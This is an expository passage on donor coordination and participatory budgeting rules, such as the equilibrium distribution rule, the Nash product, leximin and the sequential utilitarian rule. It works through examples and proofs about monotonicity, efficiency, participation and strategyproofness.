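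The size of donor 2's gift determines whether the problem arises. Until she gives $300, all her money goes to D. Between $300 and $900, each extra dollar adds 25 cents to every charity, so half of it ends up at A and B. Above $900, donor 1 no longer funds C, and donor 2's extra money goes equally to C and D. New money can therefore go straight to donor 2's own projects below $300 and above $900, but donor 1's gifts have to be re-attributed in the middle range, where both donors fund C.

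The example also shows that the EDR is not contribution incentive-compatible, because when donor 2 gives $300 more, C and D together gain only $250, rising from $400 to $650. Greger doubts that this condition makes sense for Leontief donors, whose utility is not a sum of dollars, and proves a different guarantee. If a donor gives Z more, her utility is multiplied by at least (C_N + Z)/C_N. When donor 2 goes from $100 to $400, the pool grows by 30%, so the theorem guarantees her a 30% gain, and her utility more than triples. When she goes from $400 to $500, every charity rises from $325 to $350, and her utility rises by exactly the guaranteed 7.7%.

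These knock-on effects reach further with more donors. *Balanced Donor Coordination* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with charities for shelter, nature and healthcare. Donor 1 gives $3 and has values (0, 1, 0) for the three charities. Donors 2, 3 and 4 give $1 each and have values (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1). The equilibrium is (1.50, 3.00, 1.50). If donor 3 gives $2 instead of $1, it becomes (2.00, 3.33, 1.67). Donor 3 puts all her extra money into shelter, so donor 2 no longer needs to support shelter and moves her 50 cents from there to nature and healthcare. Healthcare therefore gains 17 cents, although donor 3 places no value on it. If donor 3 still gives $1 but donor 2 comes to value shelter at 2, the equilibrium is (2, 3, 1). Healthcare then loses 50 cents, although donor 2 values it as much as before.

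### Reaching the equilibrium without an organiser

Donors can also reach the equilibrium on their own if they can see each other's gifts. Suppose they take turns, each reallocating her whole contribution in the way that is best for her given the others' current gifts. Brandt and colleagues prove that the distribution converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, as long as there is a limit on how many turns any donor has to wait.

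The proof tracks a quantity that increases with every such response. When all values are 0 or 1, this quantity is −Σ_x δ(x) · log δ(x), which is larger when the money is spread more evenly. Since the quantity cannot increase without limit, the amounts that donors want to move must shrink to zero, and the equilibrium is the only distribution at which no donor wants to move anything.

Suppose donor 2 has bypassed the pool, leaving the charities with (300, 300, 350, 350). The table shows the next few turns, with amounts rounded to the nearest dollar.

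| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After donor 2's direct gifts | 300 | 300 | 350 | 350 |
| Donor 1 re-spends her $900 | 317 | 317 | 317 | 350 |
| Donor 2 re-spends her $400 | 317 | 317 | 333 | 333 |
| Donor 1 re-spends her $900 | 322 | 322 | 322 | 333 |
| Limit | 325 | 325 | 325 | 325 |

C's funding falls by $33 in the second row, although nobody has given less. Contribution-monotonicity compares only the equilibria for two profiles, so a project can still lose funding during the move from one to the other. The process also requires donors to take money back from charities, which contribution-monotonicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

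A second version of the process uses new money, so nobody takes anything back. Each donor has, say, a monthly budget and decides how to spend it after seeing the others' most recent gifts. If donors 1 and 2 have budgets of $900 and $400 and donor 1 first gives $300 each to A, B and C, then A receives $300 in the first month, $317 in the second and $322 in the third. C receives $350, $333 and $328 over the same months. Average monthly spending converges to $325 per charity. If donors occasionally change their budgets or preferences, average spending moves towards the new equilibrium.

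This works well for a small circle of regular donors who publish what they give. It does not help with a single collection, which has no later rounds to correct the early ones. Even with repeated giving, nobody makes up A's early shortfall, which only becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the total. The method also doesn't suit a tax scheme in which millions of people choose once a year without seeing each other's choices, because donors can't take turns or respond to what others gave.

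### Donors who will trade one project for another

Cobb-Douglas utility, which economists first used to describe how output depends on labour and capital, is less extreme than Leontief utility. A donor's utility is the product of the amounts her projects receive, each raised to the power of her value for it:

u_i(δ) = Π_x δ(x)^{v_{i,x}}.

Taking logarithms gives Σ_x v_{i,x} · log δ(x), which ranks distributions in the same order. She still wants all her projects to get some money, but she will accept less for one if another gets enough extra.

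The equilibrium distribution is the same as under Leontief utility with the same values. Because utility is logarithmic, one more dollar for project x is worth about v_{i,x}/δ(x) to donor i. This is largest for the projects with the smallest δ(x)/v_{i,x}, which are her critical projects under Leontief utility. She therefore gives only to those projects, and the equilibrium has the same characterisation as before.

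The rule therefore still satisfies both monotonicity axioms, because they concern only the amounts it returns for each profile of values and contributions, and these amounts have not changed. It is no longer strategyproof, because strategyproofness depends on how donors judge the result, and a donor with Cobb-Douglas utility can sometimes gain by misreporting.

Efficiency also fails. In an example from Greger, two donors give $6 each. Donor 1 values a and b equally, and donor 2 values b and c equally. The equilibrium is (4, 4, 4), where each donor's utility is 4 × 4 = 16. If donor 1 moved $1 from a to b and donor 2 moved $1 from c to b, the distribution would be (3, 6, 3) and each would have 3 × 6 = 18. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each donor does better by not moving her dollar, whatever the other does. If only donor 1 moves a dollar, her utility falls to 3 × 5 = 15 and donor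 2's rises to 5 × 4 = 20. If donor 2 has already moved hers, donor 1 gets 20 by not moving and 18 by moving. Under Leontief utility the dilemma disappears, because (3, 6, 3) would cut each donor's utility from 4 to 3.

Brandt and colleagues also study a much wider class of utility functions, which add up a separate, strictly concave function for each project, so each extra dollar for a project is worth less than the one before. They find that a unique equilibrium still exists and that the process of taking turns still converges to it, but efficiency and strategyproofness no longer hold. The proof of contribution-monotonicity also works here if we compare the value of an extra dollar instead of the ratio of funding to value. A donor who stops paying for a project whose funding has fallen, and pays more to one whose funding has not, would be moving her money to where it is worth less to her.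 Preference-monotonicity holds in the same way if a higher value makes each extra dollar for the project worth more.

Under Cobb-Douglas utility, some rules combine efficiency with both axioms. Greger notes that the distribution with the highest Nash product is proportional to the donors' values, weighted by their contributions. If we scale each donor's values to add up to 1, which does not affect her preferences, this distribution is the one chosen by the proportional version of the uncoordinated rule. That rule satisfies both axioms whatever the donors' utilities are. In the example the rule gives (3, 6, 3), which is not an equilibrium. If donor 2 gives $3 each to b and c, donor 1 can raise her utility from 18 to 20.25 by giving $4.50 to a and $1.50 to b instead of $3 to each.

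## Why does every efficient rule fail contribution-monotonicity when projects are substitutes?

With Leontief utility, the EDR is both efficient and contribution-monotonic. With linear utility, no rule can be both, and three donors and two projects are enough to prove it.

### Three donors, two projects

Suppose donors have dichotomous preferences, so each donor's utility is the total spent on projects she approves. Donor 1 approves only project a, donor 2 approves a and b, and donor 3 approves only b. Each donor gives either $1 or nothing.

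- If only donors 1 and 2 give, the pool is $2. Donor 2's utility is 2 however we split it, and donor 1's utility is whatever a receives. Moving money from b to a would help donor 1 at no cost to donor 2, so the only efficient distribution puts $2 on a.
- If only donors 2 and 3 give, the same reasoning puts $2 on b.
- If all three give, the pool is $3. Donor 3 has joined donors 1 and 2, so contribution-monotonicity requires at least $2 on a. But donor 1 has also joined donors 2 and 3, so it requires at least $2 on b. That takes $4.

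Greger reports the best-known impossibility result for dichotomous preferences. With at least six donors and four projects, no rule can be efficient and strategyproof and also fund at least one project that each donor approves of. The argument here relies on weaker conditions, which include neither strategyproofness nor fairness.

The argument relies on two conventions. First, efficiency ignores people who give nothing, as in Brandl and colleagues' definition. If donor 3 counted before she had given anything, every split of the first $2 would be efficient. Second, the rule must return a single distribution for each profile. A rule that allows several can avoid the contradiction under the lenient standard for ties, because it may put $2 on a when we compare the full group with donors 1 and 2, and $2 on b when we compare it with donors 2 and 3. Organisers who have to pay out one split can't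 switch between the two.

The same three steps also rule out the weaker requirement that no existing donor be worse off when a new donor contributes. Donor 1's utility is the amount on a, and donor 3's is the amount on b. If neither may lose when the other joins, a and b again need $2 each. So a rule that protects only donors, not projects, still cannot be efficient.

A project can lose far more than the arriving donor gives. Suppose donor 2 gives $100 and the other two give $1 each. An efficient rule puts $101 on a when donor 3 is absent and $101 on b when donor 1 is absent. When all three are present, the total is $102, so at least one project gets $51 or less. If that project is a, donor 3's $1 gift has reduced its funding by at least $50; if it is b, donor 1's gift has done so.

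### Does the argument depend on donor 2's indifference?

With general linear utilities, a similar argument works even when every donor has a single favourite project, so the failure does not depend on donor 2 valuing a and b equally.

If only the donors whose favourite is project x contribute, an efficient rule must spend all their money on x, because that is best for every one of them. When the other donors join, contribution-monotonicity requires x to keep at least that amount. The same holds for every other project, and these minimum amounts add up to the whole pool. The rule must therefore give each donor's money to her favourite, which is the uncoordinated rule.

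That rule is not efficient. In the earlier example with values of (1.5, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1.5), both donors would be better off funding the second project together. So two donors without any ties are enough to prove the impossibility. This version does not rule out the weaker requirement, because the compromise makes both donors better off than they were alone. We need the example with donor 2 to rule that out.

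### New donors and larger gifts

Both arguments compare a pool with and without certain donors. The conflict disappears if the list of donors is fixed and donors change only how much they give.

Efficiency under linear utility depends only on which projects receive money. As Greger notes, any distribution that funds only projects funded by an efficient distribution is also efficient. We can therefore take the fixed list of donors, calculate the Nash product distribution as if they all gave the same amount, and note which projects it funds. Each donor then gives all her money to the project she likes best among these, with a fixed order for breaking ties. The result is efficient. It is also decomposable, because the Nash product rule leaves no contributing donor with zero utility, so each approves at least one funded project. If a donor on the list gives another $10, one project gains $10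 and nothing else changes.

Brandl and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the Nash product rule is not the only efficient and decomposable rule. They call such rules artificial, and it is hard to imagine a charity platform using this one, because the set of funded projects may change completely when somebody joins. Still, it shows that the conflict comes from new contributors joining, which is a problem for a public appeal, where nearly every gift comes from somebody new.

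### How the best-known rules behave

The utilitarian rule and the Nash product rule are efficient, so each must violate contribution-monotonicity in some cases. The conditional utilitarian rule, which Duddy proposed in 2015, also violates it, though it is not efficient. It gives each donor's money to whichever of her approved projects have the most support, measured by the contributions of everyone who approves them, and splits the money equally if several tie.

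The table shows what project a receives when donors 1 and 2 give $1 each and donor 3, who approves only b, gives the amount at the top. The utilitarian rule splits the pool equally when projects tie.

| Rule | $0 | $0.50 | $1 | $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Nash product | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
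| Uncoordinated | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| EDR | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

In each of the first three rows, a falls from $2 to $1.50 when donor 3 joins with $1. If the utilitarian tie were broken in favour of a, b would fall instead, from $2 before donor 1 joined to nothing. Under the two utilitarian rules, a's funding drops suddenly when donor 3's gift passes $1 and b overtakes a. Under the Nash product rule, a receives 1 + 1/(s + 1) dollars when donor 3 gives s dollars, so its funding falls steadily towards $1 as s grows, without a jump. The Nash product rule therefore fails even when no new donor joins, as in Greger's example with the same three types of donor, where one of the single-project donors doubles her gift to $2 and the other project drops from $1.50 to about $1.33.

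The three-donor argument also applies to the conditional utilitarian rule, which is efficient in the small pools of that example but can be inefficient in larger groups. Suppose donors who approve {a}, {a, b} and {a, c} give $1 each, and donors who approve {b, d} and {c, d} give $3 each. Support is $3 for a, $4 each for b and c, and $6 for d. The second donor therefore pays for b and the third for c, and the rule returns (1, 1, 1, 6). Moving the dollars on b and c to a and d gives (2, 0, 0, 7), which doubles the first donor's utility and leaves everyone else's unchanged. No donor can make this move alone, and the new split is not decomposable, because the first three donors gave $3 but the projects they approve now have only $2. Greger reports that no decomposable distribution makes one donor better off than this rule does without making another worse off.

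A related effect occurs with a fixed budget. *Population consistency* requires that if two groups of voters agree, they still get what they agreed on after they merge. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) shows that if the Nash product rule returns the same division for two groups, it also returns that division for the merged group. But if the two divisions differ but rank the projects in the same order, the share of the project ranked first in both can fall after the merger. A smaller share of a merged pool can still be more money, so this drop would not by itself violate contribution-monotonicity.

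### Why complements escape

Under Leontief utility, the EDR splits the pool of donors 1 and 2 into (1, 1). When donor 3 joins with $1, the split becomes (1.50, 1.50). Both projects gain, although donor 3 does not support a, because her dollar goes to b and allows donor 2 to move 50 cents from b to a.

With substitutes, donor 2 doesn't mind whether her money goes to a or b, so an efficient rule must spend it according to the preferences of donors who do. While donor 1 is the only one with a preference, all of it goes to a. Once donor 3 arrives, donors 1 and 3 both want donor 2's money for their own projects, and any that moves to b has to leave a. Efficient rules for substitutes put money into projects that donors agree on, and those projects change as donors join.

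With complements, donor 2 wants b funded as well, so efficiency no longer forces her money onto a. Under Leontief utility, every split that gives a between $1 and $2 is efficient for donors 1 and 2, and the same is true of b for donors 2 and 3. A rule can therefore put $1 on each project for either pair and increase both amounts when the third donor joins. An efficient rule can still fail if it gives a the full $2 from donors 1 and 2, and b the full $2 from donors 2 and 3.

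There is the same slack when the gifts are $900 and $100. Donor 1's gift alone would be distributed as (300, 300, 300, 0), and donor 2's alone as (0, 0, 50, 50). The joint distribution must therefore give at least (300, 300, 300, 50), which leaves $50 undecided because both donors support C. The EDR puts this $50 on D. If the donors had linear utility and a single favourite each, no money would be left undecided.

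### What the Nash product rule guarantees to donors

Under the Nash product rule, a project can receive less when a new donor joins, but donors still have a strong reason to join because the rule is contribution incentive-compatible. With dichotomous preferences, this means that the total spent on projects a donor does not approve never rises when she gives more.

In their proof, Brandl and colleagues track the distribution as one donor's gift grows. Let C be the size of the pool and U the fraction of it that goes to projects she approves, with U below 1. The rule maximises Σ_i C_i · log u_i, so when she gives an extra dC, her utility gets more weight.

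Now consider a test move. Increase every project she approves by a small fraction t, and pay for it by cutting every other project by the fraction t · U/(1 − U). Her utility grows by the fraction t, so the extra weight makes the move worth dC · t. The old distribution was already optimal for the old weights, so the remaining effects cancel except for a small cost, which is at most

½ · C · (U/(1 − U)) · t².

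The gain minus this cost is largest at t = (1 − U) · dC/(C · U), and a move of that size raises U by (1 − U) · dC/C. The longest part of the proof shows that the rule's actual response raises U at least as much:

dU/dC ≥ (1 − U)/C.

If U rose at exactly this rate, the amount outside her projects, C · (1 − U), would stay constant. U rises at least this fast, so that amount cannot increase, which is the guarantee.

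For other linear utilities, U becomes her utility per dollar in the pool, with her values scaled as before, and can be 1 or more. Her utility per dollar never falls as she gives more, so every extra dollar adds at least U to her utility, which in this case is at least 1. Greger proves that a Leontief donor's utility grows at least in proportion to the pool when she gives more, and this guarantee therefore holds under linear utility too.

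In the example, donor 3's first dollar raises b from nothing to $1.50, and her second raises it by another $1.17. Her first few cents are matched almost one for one because a is then receiving all of donor 2's money. If donor 2 joins last, her dollar adds exactly $1 to the total for a and b, which is the least the guarantee allows.

The extra money for b comes only from donor 2. Brandl and colleagues prove that the rule is always decomposable, with each donor's money going to projects in proportion to the utility she gets from each. After donor 3 gives $2, the split is (1.33, 2.67), so donor 2 pays 33 cents towards a and 67 cents towards b. Donor 1 therefore benefits less from donor 2's money, but her own dollar still goes entirely to a.

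According to *Fair mixing*, the rule also protects coalitions more strongly than the other rules it compares. If a group of equal contributors all approve some common project and make up α% of the donors, the amount spent on each member's approved projects averages at least α% of the pool across the group. Donors 1 and 2 are two of the three donors, and both approve a. Their utilities of 1.50 and 3 average 2.25, which is more than $2, or two thirds of the $3 pool.

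Greger also proves that the distribution is always in the core, which explains why donor 1 can do little about the newcomer. Donor 1 would like to go back to the pool she shared with donor 2, where a had $2. But donor 2's utility has risen from 2 to 3, so donor 2 has no reason to leave with her.

### Donors or projects first?

Donors who give voluntarily need a reason to use the pool. Contribution incentive-compatibility gives them one, but contribution-monotonicity does not, since even a rule that always funds the same charity satisfies it. This is the main argument for putting the donor's guarantee first, and it is strong when people are free to leave.

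This argument is weaker when contributors have another reason to take part. Brandl and colleagues give the example of workplace schemes in which the employer matches each gift. Microsoft's employees gave over $110 million in 2020, and the company's match brought the total to over $220 million. If the match is available only through the scheme, staff have a good reason to take part even under a rule that promises them less. The argument hardly applies to the tax programmes, where nobody can keep the money instead.

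The main argument for protecting projects is the earlier one, that a charity may already have spent the money. Donors may also want projects protected, since donor 1 would prefer that donor 3 stay out of the pool. A scheme whose members gain from keeping others out may grow slowly, even if everyone who joins is better off for it.

For a single collection that pays out at the end, the donor's guarantee therefore seems more important. If a pool pays out as gifts arrive, organisers can reduce the risk to projects by paying each one early only what it has received from donors who approve nothing else. Any decomposable rule gives a project at least that much, and new gifts never reduce this minimum. In the example, the organisers could pay $1 each to a and b at once and hold donor 2's dollar until the collection closes. This helps little if most donors approve many projects, since nearly all the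 money would then have to wait.

Another option is to close the pool every month and apply the Nash product rule to each month's gifts separately. No project returns money, and every donor keeps her guarantee within the month. But the totals depend on the order in which donors give. If donors 1 and 2 give in January and donor 3 in February, the result is (2, 1), and if donors 2 and 3 give in January and donor 1 in February, it is (1, 2). The result can also be inefficient. Suppose a donor who approves a and x gives $1 in January, and one who approves b and x gives $1 in February. The rule may fund a and then b, although spending the $2 on x would have doubled both donors' utility.

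## Can a project lose money by gaining a supporter?

Yes, one more approval can slightly reduce a project's funding under the Nash product rule, and can cut it by a third under the leximin rule. Under several other rules, an extra approval never reduces a project's funding, but each of those rules has some other drawback.

Suppose a city lets each voter direct $100 of its budget and asks only which projects she approves, so that preferences are dichotomous. With these approval ballots, preference-monotonicity requires that a project not receive less when a voter adds it to her ballot.

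### Four rules and five voters

Brandl and colleagues compare rules on a small profile with projects a, b, c and d and the ballots {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c}, {b, d} and {a}. Project a has three supporters and the others have two each.

The utilitarian rule gives all $500 to a, which has the most approvals, and the two voters who approve b get nothing they want.

Under the conditional utilitarian rule, each voter funds the most popular of her own projects. Three voters pay for a. The voters with ballots {b, c} and {b, d} both face ties, so they each pay $50 to both projects on their ballots.

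The leximin rule, the egalitarian rule in *Fair mixing*, makes the smallest utility as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. In this example it gives $250 each to a and b, so every voter has a utility of $250.

Let each voter's weight be 100/u_i, where u_i is her utility in dollars, and let a project's weighted support be the sum of its supporters' weights. Weighted support measures how much another dollar for the project would raise the logarithm of the Nash product. The Nash product rule returns a distribution exactly when every project that gets money has a weighted support of 1 and no other project has more. With $300 on a and $200 on b, each supporter of a has weight 1/3 and each supporter of b has weight 1/2, so both projects have a weighted support of 1. Projects c and d get nothing and each have 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, so this is the distribution the rule returns.

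Brandl and colleagues also give an iterative method for finding this distribution. The projects start with equal amounts, and in each round every voter divides her $100 among her approved projects in proportion to their current totals. The first two rounds give (200, 100, 100, 100) and (233, 100, 83, 83), and the amounts converge to (300, 200, 0, 0).

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
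| Utilitarian | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian | 300 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Leximin | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Nash product | 300 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The conditional utilitarian split is inefficient here too, because moving $50 from c to a and $50 from d to b would help the voter who approves only a, without hurting anyone.

### Nine voters and a falling share

The smallest failure of the Nash product rule that Brandl and colleagues report has four projects and nine voters. Project d starts with two thirds of the budget, but when voter 1 changes her ballot to support it, its share falls to 65.8%. The ballots below reproduce both outcomes.

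| Voters | Ballot | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a}, then {a, d} | 300 | 746 |
| 2 | {a, b} | 300 | 231 |
| 3 | {a, c} | 300 | 231 |
| 4 and 5 | {b, d} | 600 | 669 |
| 6 and 7 | {c, d} | 600 | 669 |
| 8 and 9 | {b, c, d} | 600 | 746 |

Before the change, a gets $300 and d gets $600. Afterwards, a gets $154, b and c get $77 each, and d gets $592. So d gets $8 less after going from six supporters to seven.

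Projects b and c cause this. Before the change, voters 1 to 3 each have weight 1/3 and the other six each have weight 1/6. The weighted support of a is 3 × 1/3 = 1 and that of d is 6 × 1/6 = 1, but b and c each also have 1/3 + 4 × 1/6 = 1. They receive nothing, but any increase in their weighted support would bring them money.

When voter 1 also approves d, all $900 is on projects she approves, and her weight drops from 1/3 to 1/9. The weighted support of a falls to 7/9 and that of d rises to 10/9, so money should move from a to d. If a and d were the only projects, the rule would give $225 to a and $675 to d, and d would gain $75.

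But that would leave voters 2 and 3 with only $225 each, since they relied on a. Their weights rise to 0.44, which lifts the weighted support of b and c to about 1.04, so both should now get money. Some of it comes from d, because all of d's earlier supporters also approve b or c and so lose little. Compared with the split of $225 and $675, voters 2 and 3 gain $6 each, voters 4 to 7 lose $6 each, and voters 8 and 9 gain $71 each. Voter 1 loses $154, but from the whole budget, so her loss lowers the product by less than the others' gains raise it. In this second step d loses $83, more than the $75 it gained in the first.

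The rule splits each voter's $100 among her approved projects in proportion to what those projects receive, so the same loss appears in the individual payments. Voter 1 now pays $79 to d, but voters 4 to 9, who used to give d all their money, now give a combined $87 to b and c.

If voter 1 likes both a and d, she does better by leaving d off her ballot. The projects she likes then receive $900 instead of $746, and d also receives more money.

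The leximin rule fails on the same ballots, and by much more. Before the change, voter 1 wants only a, and voters 4 to 7 need b, c or d. The smallest utility cannot exceed $450, and only an equal split between a and d gives every voter at least that much. After the change, the maximum is still $450, but many more distributions reach it. Any split in which a and d get the same amount, b and c get the same amount, and the two amounts add up to $450 gives voters 2 to 7 exactly $450. Among these splits, the rule maximizes the smallest utility of voters 1, 8 and 9, which leads to (300, 150, 150, 300), where all three have $600. Project d therefore loses $150, a third of its money, after gaining a supporter.

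### How much can a project lose?

Brandl and colleagues have found no example in which the Nash product rule violates the axiom by a large amount, but this does not prove that none exists. An inequality in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), by Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, implies a limit on the size of any violation. If p is the Nash product distribution and q is any other distribution of the same budget, then the average of u_j(q)/u_j(p) over all voters is at most 1.

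Let p be the distribution before voter i adds project x to her ballot, and q the distribution after. We apply the inequality twice, once with the old ballots and once with the new ones, with p and q swapped. For every voter except i, the two ratios are reciprocals, so they add up to at least 2. The total over all n voters is at most 2n, so voter i's two ratios add up to at most 2.

Write s and s′ for what her original projects receive before and after, and X and X′ for what project x receives. Then

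s′/s + (s + X)/(s′ + X′) ≤ 2.

If r stands for s′/s, this rearranges to

X′ ≥ (X + s · (1 − r)²)/(2 − r),

and the right-hand side is always more than X/2. So one extra approval can never cost a project half of its money under the Nash product rule.

The guarantee is probably far from tight. For the nine ballots it ensures only that d keeps at least $439 of its $600, and d actually keeps $592. A sports club that wanted to profit from this failure would also need to know nearly every ballot to work out which supporters to send away, and it would gain only about one per cent more money. The leximin failure is more worrying because it is large and doesn't depend on a fine balance in the number of voters. Leximin treats voters with identical ballots as one, so d would still lose a third if each of the nine ballots were cast by a large group.

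The Nash product rule's results can also be hard to explain. In the nine-voter example, b and c each receive (7 − √22)/27 of the budget. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* argues that such numbers can only be approximated in practice, and that checking the outcome by hand would hardly convince a layperson.

### Raising the weights step by step

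Both failures happen because a new approval changes the voter's utility, which shifts the balance between the projects she already supported. The sequential utilitarian rule avoids this by fixing each voter's weight once she has spent her money. According to Aziz and colleagues, Anna Bogomolnaia and co-authors first suggested the rule, and Brandl and co-authors later rediscovered it.

1. Every voter starts with weight 1. The target t is the largest number of approvals that any project has.
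2. Each voter who approves a project whose weighted support has reached t pays her $100 to it, in equal parts if several of her projects have reached t. Her weight never changes again.
3. The weights of all voters who still have money rise together until another project reaches t. Then step 2 applies again, until everybody has paid.

With the five voters, the target is 3. Project a reaches it at once, and its three supporters pay. The weights of the other two voters then rise. When they reach 1.5, their joint favourite, b, has weighted support 3, while c and d each have 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. So b gets $200, and the result is the same as under the Nash product rule.

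The rule is decomposable because each voter pays only for projects she approves. To show that it is also efficient, Brandl and colleagues use the fact that a distribution is efficient exactly when it maximises the weighted sum of utilities for some positive weights. A dollar for a project adds that project's weighted support to the sum. When the procedure ends, every project with money has weighted support t. No project has more, because once a project reaches t, all its supporters have paid and their weights no longer change. No other distribution can therefore have a larger weighted sum, so none can make one voter better off without making another worse off.

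To see why the rule is preference-monotonic, suppose a voter adds x to her ballot. If x already had the most approvals, alone or tied, it now has more than any other project. Each of its supporters then pays it their full $100, so x receives at least as much as before.

If x had fewer than t approvals, the target stays the same. Until x reaches it, the new approval adds to x's weighted support and has no effect on other projects, voters' weights or payments. The added support makes x reach the target sooner, when every supporter who would have paid x under the old ballots still has her $100. She gives all of it to x, unless another of her projects reaches the target at the same moment, in which case she divides it. But under the old ballots she would have paid that other project at this moment and x nothing. So x receives at least as much from each voter as before.

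The nine-voter example shows the difference. With the original ballots, the target is 6 and voters 4 to 9 pay $600 to d. The weights of voters 1 to 3 rise to 2, when a, b and c reach the target together. Projects a, b, c and d receive $200, $50, $50 and $600. If voter 1 approves d, the target is 7 and she pays d at the start. The projects then receive $100, $50, $50 and $700, so d gains exactly her $100.

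The rule gives up participation, meaning that a voter can get a worse outcome by joining. A new voter can raise the target, or make one of her projects reach it earlier, so that its supporters stop at lower weights. Other projects then need more weight from the remaining voters, and the order in which they reach the target can change to her disadvantage. The known failure has 45 voters. Brandl and colleagues found none with four projects and up to 14 voters, or with five projects and up to 10, but this doesn't rule out failures in a city with thousands of voters.

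### Letting voters pay in turn

The weights in this procedure are hard to explain to a voter, and several economists and computer scientists have looked for something simpler. *Sequential Payment Rules* studies a class of rules in which voters pay for projects one after another. A payment schedule sets how each voter divides her $100 among her projects in the order they come up. In each round, the rule finds the project whose supporters would pay the most in total at that point, collects their payments and removes the project from the list.

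The maximum payment rule gives the project with the most supporters all of those supporters' money, then repeats the count with the remaining voters. Speroni di Fenizio and Gewurz had used the same procedure in 2019 to turn approval ballots into votes for parties.

The other extreme is the uncoordinated rule, where a voter pays all her approved projects the same amount, regardless of their order. Many schedules lie in between. In one that the paper highlights, each payment is a third of the one before, so a voter with two approved projects pays $75 to the first and $25 to the second.

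Only the two extremes are preference-monotonic. For the maximum payment rule, the argument is the same as for the sequential utilitarian rule. The new approval has no effect until x comes up. This happens no later than before, and at that point at least as many of x's supporters still have money.

With any other schedule, adding x to a ballot changes what the voter would pay to her other projects, which can alter the order before x comes up. In one example with the one-third schedule and thirteen voters, four approve {a, b}, four approve {b, c}, three approve {a} and two approve {c}.

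- Projects a and b can both collect $600 in the first round and c can collect $500. If ties go in alphabetical order, a comes first. The voters with ballot {a, b} have only $25 each left for b, so c comes next and collects $500.
- Now one of the voters who approve only a approves c as well. She would pay a only $75, so a could collect $575, and b comes first. The four voters with ballot {b, c} pay b $75 each and have only $25 each left for c, which ends up with $325.

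Project c has lost $175 by gaining a supporter. Her approval weakened a, which had been holding back c's main rival b.

The maximum payment rule also does fairly well on fairness, which is why its authors prefer it to the uncoordinated rule. They measure fairness by average fair share, which protects groups whose members all approve a common project and which the Nash product rule satisfies in full. Under the maximum payment rule, the average utility in such a group is always at least half the amount the group controls. The one-third schedule guarantees two thirds, and no rule in the class guarantees more. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes*, a revised version of the same paper, concludes that this small gain isn't worth giving up monotonicity.

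By contrast, the uncoordinated rule guarantees no fixed fraction. Suppose ten voters with $100 each all approve project a, and each also approves nine projects that nobody else wants. Funding a alone would give each voter a utility of $1,000. If they divide their money equally among the projects they approve, a gets $100 and each voter's own nine projects get $90 together, so her utility is $190. In the worst case, the guarantees of the conditional utilitarian and sequential utilitarian rules also shrink in proportion to the number of voters.

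The maximum payment rule is not efficient, because it ignores voters once they have paid. Suppose three voters approve {a, b}, three {b, d}, one {a, c}, two {c, d} and one {a}. Project b has the most supporters, with six, so it collects $600 first. Among the four voters left, c has three supporters and a and d have two each, so c collects $300 and a gets the last $100. If $300 moved from b to a and $300 from c to d, the voter who approves only a would get $400 instead of $100, and no other voter would be worse off. The sequential utilitarian rule avoids this inefficiency. The six voters who paid for b keep their weight, so a and d reach the target before c does, and the result is $200 for a, $600 for b, nothing for c and $200 for d.

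In the worst case, every voter's utility could be higher by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of voters. The factor is smaller when there are few projects. The revised paper shows that it is no more than √m/(2 − 2/√m) for m projects, which is 2 for four projects and about 3.1 for twenty-five.

Participation fails too. Suppose there are thirteen voters, of whom one approves {a, b}, four approve {b}, two {a, c}, two {a}, three {c, d} and one {d}, with ties again broken alphabetically. Projects a, b and c have five supporters each. Project a comes first and collects $500, and b and d then collect $400 each. Now a fourteenth voter joins, who approves b and d. Project b comes first and collects $600. Among the remaining voters, c has five supporters and a and d have four each, so c collects $500, then a gets $200 and d gets $100. The new voter's projects receive $700 in total,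 down from $800 without her, even though she added $100.

The table compares the rules. The last column shows what d receives in the nine-voter example before and after voter 1 approves d.

| Rule | Efficient | Decomposable | Preference-monotonic | Participation | Funding of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes | yes | 900 → 900 |
| Conditional utilitarian | no | yes | yes | yes | 600 → 700 |
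| Leximin | yes | no | no | yes | 450 → 300 |
| Nash product | yes | yes | no | yes | 600 → 592 |
| Sequential utilitarian | yes | yes | yes | no | 600 → 700 |
| Maximum payment | no | yes | yes | no | 600 → 700 |
| Uncoordinated | no | yes | yes | yes | 267 → 317 |

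## Does strategyproofness imply preference-monotonicity, or the other way round?

In the nine-voter example, the Nash product rule gives project d less when voter 1 starts to approve it, and a voter who likes both a and d does better by leaving d off her ballot. Under linear utility, every strategyproof rule is preference-monotonic, so if a project can lose money by gaining a supporter, some voter can benefit from misreporting her preferences. However, not every preference-monotonic rule is strategyproof, and under Leontief utility neither property implies the other.

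### Two lies that cannot both pay

Suppose a donor's list of values, one for each project, changes from v to v′ while everyone else's reports stay the same. Let δ be the distribution when she reports v, and δ′ when she reports v′. Under linear utility, a donor with values v gets utility v · δ = Σ_x v_x · δ(x) from δ.

Strategyproofness gives two inequalities. A donor whose true values are v must not gain by reporting v′, and a donor whose true values are v′ must not gain by reporting v:

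v · δ ≥ v · δ′ and v′ · δ′ ≥ v′ · δ.

Adding them and rearranging gives

(v′ − v) · (δ′ − δ) ≥ 0.

If only her value for project x has risen, every term in this product except the one for x is zero, which leaves (v′_x − v_x) · (δ′(x) − δ(x)) ≥ 0. The first factor is positive, so δ′(x) ≥ δ(x), which is preference-monotonicity. Brandt and colleagues credit the result to Brandl and colleagues.

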